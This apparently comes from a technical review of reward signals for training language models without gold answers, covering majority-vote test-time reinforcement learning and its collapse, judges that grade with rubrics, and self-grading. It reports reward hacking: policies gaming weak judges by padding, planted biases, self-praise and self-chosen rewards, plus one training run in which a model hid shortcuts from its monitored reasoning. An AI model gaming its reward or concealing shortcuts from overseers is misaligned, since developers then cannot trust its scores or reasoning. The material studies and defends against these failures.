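*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways the vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less probable one. More samples reduce only the second kind of error. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85%. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time, so extra samples make the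 result worse.

Votes alone can't show that the most probable answer is wrong, so Wang and colleagues address only the sampling error. They make updates more cautious when the vote is divided. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Early gains, then collapse

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, scoring its answers by majority vote in one run and against gold answers in another. The voting run at first matched or beat the gold run on three competition benchmarks, but later its majority-vote score kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and tried other scores based on confidence. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after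 about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The scores failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding sequence probability, which favors short responses, led to overly brief answers. Rewarding low entropy or a high average log probability led to repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict again.

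The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding high average log probability. After 100 passes, the model's most likely response had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

But training on one problem could correct the model's answers to another. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. In every case, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Sharpening on a single problem cannot explain this, because the training rewarded mostly wrong answers to a different question.

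The number of training problems also mattered. In runs of 600 steps with 32 problems per step, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Total training was the same in each run, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem set and about 38 times in the 512-problem set. In an extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two competition benchmarks still improved.

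He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL distance from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but the difference seems too small to explain why some runs stay stable and others collapse. Small sets are still safer for this kind of training. For instance, when the model trained on the 40 questions of one competition, its accuracy rose and stayed up.

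### Using collapse as a test, and a check that held up

Some models collapse much sooner than others, and He and colleagues use this to predict which ones will benefit from training on gold answers. They measure the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the scores given by voting match the scores that gold answers would give. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from gold-answer training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Training all seven on gold answers took 5.6 times as many tokens as this test.

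Training does not require gold answers, but the 1% threshold compares scores with gold scores. A developer without gold answers would therefore need another sign of collapse, although the paper describes the indicator as not needing them. Seven models are also too few to show how well the prediction would hold for other model families.

For comparison, the researchers tried Countdown, a task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. It wrote expressions and then, with a second prompt, judged whether each one was correct. Accuracy rose much further than with an entropy score. The judgements became less reliable around step 200, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising.

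He and colleagues count this as an external reward, although the model still gives the verdict. The reward is closer to a judge score on an easily judged task, and a program could check the arithmetic exactly. The base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just above 60% to more than 80%.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

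Training often improves the vote itself, rather than only raising single responses to the original vote's accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), an earlier method that trains a model on its votes for the test questions themselves. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's average single response was also more accurate than the original vote.

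Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each prompt contributes a proposed change to the model's weights, and the software adds these up before updating the model. With 128 prompts in a batch, the other prompts determined nearly all of the change in the Qwen3 models' output on a given prompt, and that prompt's own contribution accounted for only about 0.1%.

A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the prompts analyzed. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of those prompts.

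To measure the total effect of wrong votes, they compare the update from votes with the one that gold answers would have produced from the same responses:

vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × gold update + misdirection

Shrinkage shortens the step in the gold direction, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part of the vote update at right angles to the gold update, and it changes where the training leads. After 20 steps of training on votes, shrinkage was 2% and misdirection was 24% of the length of the gold update, so the vote and gold updates were about 14 degrees apart.

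Wrong votes misdirect the update only slightly if they push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred unrelated errors of length 1 add up to a total length of about 10, while a hundred identical ones add up to 100. Correct votes push partly in the same direction across problems, so their contributions add up faster than unrelated errors. In the measurements, the shared part of the gold updates outweighed the parts specific to each prompt once a batch had about 40 to 65 prompts.

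### Comparing the two updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Even two gold updates don't match perfectly when they come from different prompts, so the cosine between them is the benchmark. The last column gives the estimated cosine for a very large batch, corrected for this sampling noise, with a 95% interval. The estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

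| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, votes agreed with gold answers about as well as was possible given the noise. These measurements were taken before training, and the intervals for the Llama models are too wide to rule out a modest difference.

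The comparison also leaves out prompts on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because gold answers give no update there. Voting can still produce an update on these prompts, and if every response is wrong, any majority answer is wrong too. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of 256 prompts were left out. Including them left the estimated direction almost unchanged, at 0.985, but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 43% to 75% of the gold update. The extra errors mostly cancelled on average, but not within a single batch.

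### Why the pattern of errors matters more than the number

If unrelated scoring errors are harmless, training should still work when many scores are randomly wrong. Suppose we flip 30% of gold scores at random. A correct response then scores 0.7 on average instead of 1, and a wrong one scores 0.3 instead of 0. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the average update is 40% as large but has the same direction.

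Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that followed a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. They applied both to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tested several other scores on them:

| Score | Responses scored wrongly | Estimated cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Gold, random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
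| Gold, random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Gold, flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Gold, flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

Flipping scores at random left the update's direction intact, though the result for 30% flipped was too noisy for a reliable interval. Flipping about the same share of scores based on length turned the update slightly away from gold.

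A learned reward model has a milder version of the same problem. It tends to favour certain kinds of response, such as confident ones, on every prompt. These preferences add up across a batch, so a larger batch would not remove the error. Its cosine was 0.982, so the update was only about 11 degrees off, but the cosine's interval excluded 1, unlike the majority vote's. Self-certainty varied more between models. After adjustment for length, its cosine was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

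In ranking the town council summaries, a judge that misreads a different detail in each report would do less harm than one that always ranks the longer summary higher, even if both picked the wrong summary equally often.

### Why gold answers still did better

Scoring with votes and scoring with gold answers led to different results, even though single updates agreed. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts with each kind of score. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from gold answers. Gold answers also raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, but training on votes raised it only to 77.2%, about a quarter of that improvement.

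Training corrected some of the model's wrong majority votes. Before training, the vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. Of the 68 votes that had been right, three became wrong. Only one of the 134 problems was in the training set, so most of the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

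One possible reason for the remaining gap is that small errors accumulate. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random score and 0.400 for gold updates. The errors were almost unrelated, but they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap, which suggests noise within each batch was not the main cause.

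The votes also have to come from the current model. At step 20, the original model's votes were right on 33% of prompts and the current model's on 35%. Yet updates based on the original model's votes achieved only 63% of the step in the gold direction, compared with 98% for updates based on the current model's votes. Reusing the original votes throughout training would therefore lose much of the benefit.

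These training runs lasted only 26 steps, which is too short to show whether wrong votes keep cancelling up to the point where He and colleagues saw collapse. They also used only one model, and earlier research found that models from its family can improve even when trained with scores unrelated to correctness.

### How a shared drift can take over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies that later stage and asks why collapse needs many problems. Ding starts with a simplified model of *N* problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. Some parameters each affect only one problem, while a shared parameter moves all the answers in the same direction. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a habit of giving short answers or a preference for a certain number.

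When the software takes three samples per problem and rewards the majority, the average push towards plus is:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where *p* is the probability of answering plus. Suppose half the problems have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0.4. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so the shared parameter stays where it is. If chance moves the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, and the shared parameter moves further towards plus.

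When the model is confident in its answers, training counteracts the same drift. If the probabilities start at 0.90 and 0.10 and chance moves them to 0.92 and 0.125, the pushes are 0.062 and −0.082, so the shared parameter moves back. Training switches from amplifying the drift to counteracting it once the preferred answer's probability exceeds about 0.79.

Training is therefore a race between two processes. Each problem becomes more confident in its own answer, but it gets only 1/*N* of the training signal. The shared parameter gets a contribution from every problem, so adding problems doesn't slow it down. With more problems, the model stays uncertain for longer and the drift has more time to grow. Ding estimates that collapse begins at around

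N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here λ is the strength of the shared effect, δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. By this formula, halving λ allows about four times as many problems.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and problems starting at 62% confidence, the threshold was about 536 problems. With far more problems than that, every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, while the voting score approached its maximum. The threshold is close to He and colleagues' 512 only by coincidence, because Ding chose the value of λ.

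Sharing can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, all the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. In the simulations, when this effect was strong enough, the model did not collapse however many problems there were.

### Removing the shared direction

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the preference between the two answers. That network could not shift every answer the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and it occurred in virtually every run when the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that a shared direction caused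 the collapse in this network.

Predicting collapse in advance was harder. Predictions from the network's initial state ranked the risk fairly well but were correct in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One configuration with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned a rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the task. A developer who watches only for identical answers could miss this failure.

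Language models do show the simpler kind. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't Peek at the Answer*, 2026) counted the different final answers in each batch while training a model on votes. The number dropped sharply as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch.

Their remedy leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training can change them only indirectly, through the reasoning and the shared weights. Training then stayed stable on all three models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for gold answers. The voting result comes from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the difference at the end of training was larger. The method also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a score based on each answer's share of the votes and added votes from pairwise comparisons,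 so the gain in accuracy may not come from leaving out the answer tokens.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

Wilson and colleagues and Ding agree that errors do lasting damage when they push many problems in the same direction. They differ on whether errors stay unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction in the errors of real language models over a few steps. Ding showed how a tiny shared drift could grow over a longer run but did not test a pretrained language model. Both could be right about different stages of training.

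Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied prompts, because errors may accumulate when training returns to the same ones. Under Ding's theory, by contrast, a large set is riskier if the model is uncertain about many of the problems. The experiments by He and colleagues fit Ding's theory better, since training was stable on 32 problems repeated 600 times but not on larger sets.

A decisive test of Ding's explanation would be to train a language model on votes until it collapses, using sets of different sizes. At regular intervals, researchers would measure how closely the errors align across prompts and steps, and how far an update on one problem pushes the others towards the same answer. If Ding is right, the errors should start to share a direction before accuracy falls, and this shared direction should grow larger in the bigger sets. Removing it from each update should then prevent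 the collapse while keeping the early gains. If the errors stay unrelated until accuracy has already fallen, or if removing the shared direction doesn't help, something else must start the decline. Ye and colleagues' method is a rough version of this removal, but it blocks the answer tokens rather than a measured direction.

### When the model is too weak

Unrelated errors can cancel only if there is a correct signal left over. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500:

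| Model size | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
| 1.5B | 3.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| 7B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |

Training on voted answers worked nearly as well as training on gold answers for the two largest models, but the smallest model lost its ability to solve these problems. Early in training, it often produced no correct response to a problem, so the winning answer was wrong.

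A model with a low benchmark score may still be strong enough to improve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8%, far below the smallest model, and reached 53.6% by training on votes. It may have had abilities that its original answers did not show, for instance because of their format. The share of training problems for which some samples are correct is probably a better guide, although measuring it requires gold answers for a small test set.

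Roy and colleagues' smallest model did much better when they trained it on only the two easiest of five difficulty levels than when they included harder problems, and it had nearly collapsed by the time they added the fourth level. To address this, they started with easy problems and skipped any prompt on which no two responses agreed. Together with extra problems written by a language model, these changes brought the smallest model to 32.8%, close to the 33.8% it reached with gold answers.

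### Correcting false majorities with tools

Skipping divided votes does nothing about a wrong answer that most samples share. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, bring in outside evidence for this case:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program.
3. Software runs the program and compares its result with the solution's final answer.
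4. A solution whose answer matches gets extra votes, usually five instead of one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the training target.

In the earlier example, four of the eight candidates ended in 42 and two in the correct answer, 36. If only those two pass the check, 36 wins by ten votes to four, and the update reinforces the correct answer.

Liao and colleagues compared this method with plain voting on five models and three maths benchmarks, and the method did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any single result. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of five points is one or two more problems solved.

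The checks changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems. A majority vote over 16 samples from the untrained model was right on only about 19% of AIME problems, so the checks must have left most of its wrong majority answers unchanged. A program translated from a faulty solution can repeat the fault, in which case a match shows only that the solution is consistent with itself.

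The checker was correct about 73% of the time, so unverified solutions keep one vote. Counting only verified solutions was less reliable because it discarded good solutions along with bad ones. With a very weak checker, the training targets became less stable than under plain voting.

The benefit was largest on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Liao and colleagues had the checker translate each solution into logical constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether constraints can all hold at once. Training with these checks raised accuracy to 78.5%.

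## Detecting a gamed score and testing for real improvement

A policy games a score when training raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The score rises whether or not quality improves, so developers need a second source of evidence. For votes and confidence scores, they can detect a collapse by checking the policy's outputs against gold answers on a test set. Open-ended tasks such as the council summaries have no gold answers, and most of the recent evidence about gaming on such tasks comes from judges that grade with rubrics.

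### Checking a judge's new credits

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one judge to supply the reward and different judges to evaluate the result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but training did not use the panel's grades.

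The researchers trained with two judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run.

Every 25 steps, the researchers compared the training judge's grades with the panel's on 300 test prompts per field. They looked only at criteria that the training judge marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one, because these show what the policy has just learned to get credit for:

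rejected share = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rejected share is 40%. The results were:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

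With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so the problem is not limited to small models.

Gaming may not explain all of the rise. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, grading errors make up a larger share of its new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

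The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' grades with experts' pass/fail labels, about 3,200 each in medicine and science. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits the panel rejected in its runs may have been correct. The experts had labelled responses from GPT-4 models, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well any judge grades responses that training has optimised.

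### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. If a criterion asks when the library will close and why, a summary might get credit for the date alone.
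- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated. A summary might say that the library will close, and the judge might infer that it also reports a council vote.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic without making the right claim. It might mention parking charges when the criterion asks whether they went up.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors but doesn't eliminate any one kind. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first kind.

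### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a test that needs only the policy and the rubrics:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log probability of each response's tokens with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate it again for the same response without the rubric.
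4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all responses.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write from the prompt alone what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training score kept rising until about the end. Across three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the checkpoint with the highest training score. Both losses are small, so the main benefit of tracking the gap here would have been to stop useless training early.

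The gap does not measure whether the rubric is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but those runs had a different problem.

### When the rubric leaves things out

The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the same model before this training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

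The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving out something unwanted. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Medical responses became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

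However, the judges without rubrics may have favoured the original model, because they were instructed to count false claims and to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The same training run also improved the model's HealthBench score, though about three-quarters of that benchmark's weight also rewards responses for what they include. The study has no human comparisons, which would be the best way to settle which model is better.

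### How quickly a policy finds a bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weakness a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one. One judge graded each response normally, and a second checked for a feature such as certain words, a certain layout, a blessing or self-praise:

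reward = normal grade + 0.5 if the feature is present

The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when training began to raise the bonus instead of the grade. They trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of feature and dataset, and gaming appeared in six.

On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the favoured words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matched how often each feature had occurred in good responses relative to bad ones during the first 60 steps. The odds of the favoured words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, compared with 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. A feature that often appears in good responses spreads early because training rewards it along with the good work, and at that stage it looks harmless.

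On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. When it was trained with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. But in the instruction-following experiments, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some models learned habits that happen to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

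### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If most rubrics include "well organised", a policy can earn that credit on most prompts by opening with a bulleted list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random part of each rubric at each step. All candidates for one prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

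The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded responses to prompts from two other datasets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from this stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

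| Model and field | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the later average with dropout, by about 10 to 20 points in science. Picking the best checkpoint inflates the peak a little, but not by 10 to 20 points. A developer with a trustworthy evaluator would therefore gain more by keeping the peak checkpoint than by using dropout, which mainly helps developers who can't tell where the peak is.

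Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing, 50% dropout removes both only about a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's scores further for every model in both fields. Too much dropout also hurt performance. At 60%, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score was half a point lower than with no dropout.

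Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which candidates differ most. It averaged 27.0% in medicine, below the 28.2% for ordinary training, perhaps because the policy was learning to game those criteria. Each of these results comes from one training run.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion. If a judge gives it full marks and another model confirms a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. One rubric about the capital of France, for example, allowed full marks for a response that named Paris but placed it in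 Asia.

After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Accuracy was 74.0% for the best competing method, 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass, and 72.8% for rubrics revised using ordinary responses instead of ones designed to exploit the rubrics. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

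In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how easily generated rubrics reward false confidence. They used questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents. One asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no trials on preventing infection. A generated rubric treated the missing trials as proof that the probability was zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents give no such figure scored 36.

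On 150 such tasks, an attacking model tried to get an unsupported answer to score at least as high as the honest one. It succeeded 8% to 26% of the time, depending on which of 11 models had written the rubric. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the attacks never succeeded against rubrics based on the researchers' own records of which claims the evidence allowed.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trains the policy without a judge. The policy learns from a version of itself that has the rubric in its prompt, using one response per prompt. The resulting policy met about as many criteria as policies trained with a judge and GRPO, although GRPO with a stronger judge did better in some settings. This method removes the judge's errors from training but leaves any errors in the rubric.

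### A model that chooses its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far a policy can drift when the score has no criteria. Zhong used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts. The prompts, most of them about the model itself, included questions about its feelings, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward it would give, from 0 to 9, and used that number as the answer's reward. In 30 runs, the follow-up question only asked for a grade. In another 30, it told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

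Training rewarded the grading reply only for giving a valid number, so it did not directly teach the model to grade generously. The model already did so in a test before training, where it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies to the plain grading question, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. Scores that repeat this often separate few candidates, so small accidental differences can steer the training.

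All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two ended up quite alike. Some models claimed human-like feelings, others expressed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and some wrote hyphenated nonsense. One model praised its own response as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models took on other identities, including Llama 3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

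Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious or suffering hard to interpret. Zhong therefore also plotted the results without the models that did this most. The prompts were unusual because questions about a model's inner life have no agreed answers to grade against. A self-grade for council summaries would probably drift less, particularly with a rubric.

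Other work examines why self-grading is risky. Africa and Ting's *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?* gives mathematical conditions under which a model always gets more reward by controlling the reward than by doing the task. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2026) attributes the risk to noisy rewards, rewards too closely tied to the model's own predictions, and an imbalance between excess credit for wrong answers and missing credit for right ones. *Co-RL* has another model supply the reward, which makes the reward less dependent on the model's own predictions. The method also improved models that handle images, by an average of 2.3% to 7.2% across four benchmarks.

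### Whether the score should read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and a judge can grade both or only the answer. Grading the reasoning could catch a correct answer reached by luck. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues for rewarding the reasoning directly, with rubrics that change during training, because a fixed reward model can be gamed and struggles as the reasoning changes.

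The policy can learn to write reasoning that scores well, regardless of what actually produces its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

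This was one run with a penalty, and rewarding sound steps in a proof may have different effects. But any score that includes the reasoning, such as a confidence score averaged over the whole response, puts some pressure on how the model presents that reasoning. The safer default is to score only the final answer and keep the reasoning as separate evidence. For example, if a model's reasoning mentions padding a summary to please the judge, the developer can fix the judge without training the model to stop mentioning it.

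### An evaluator from outside the training

The first test of a trained model is a grade from an evaluator that played no part in training. The evaluator should come from a different model family, use prompts that the policy has not trained on, and grade at least once without the training rubric. The trend across checkpoints matters more than the level. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount raises every checkpoint's score equally, so this bias can't make its scores fall while the training score rises. But an evaluator's errors can change as the policy changes, so even a clear trend needs some human checking.

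The measured rate of gaming can depend heavily on the evaluator. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model setup that judged whether each answer was dishonest. The measured rate of successful attacks was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the setup. A reported gaming rate therefore means little without the evaluator and its instructions.

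### A small sample checked by people

Human judgements are too expensive for every candidate, but a few hundred can test the finished model. Raters see a response from the original model and one from the trained model, in random order and without being told which is which, and pick the better one. If the trained model wins a share *p* of *n* pairs, the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p) / n]

With 200 pairs and a win share near one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the trained model has to win about 57% of the pairs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving the error to 1.8 points takes 800 pairs. At five minutes a pair, 200 pairs take about 17 hours.

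Rating errors make real differences look smaller. If the trained model is truly better on 60% of prompts and raters pick the wrong response 20% of the time, it will win 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. With a sample of 200, that could easily be statistically indistinguishable from 50%. A null result from a small sample therefore rules out only a large improvement.

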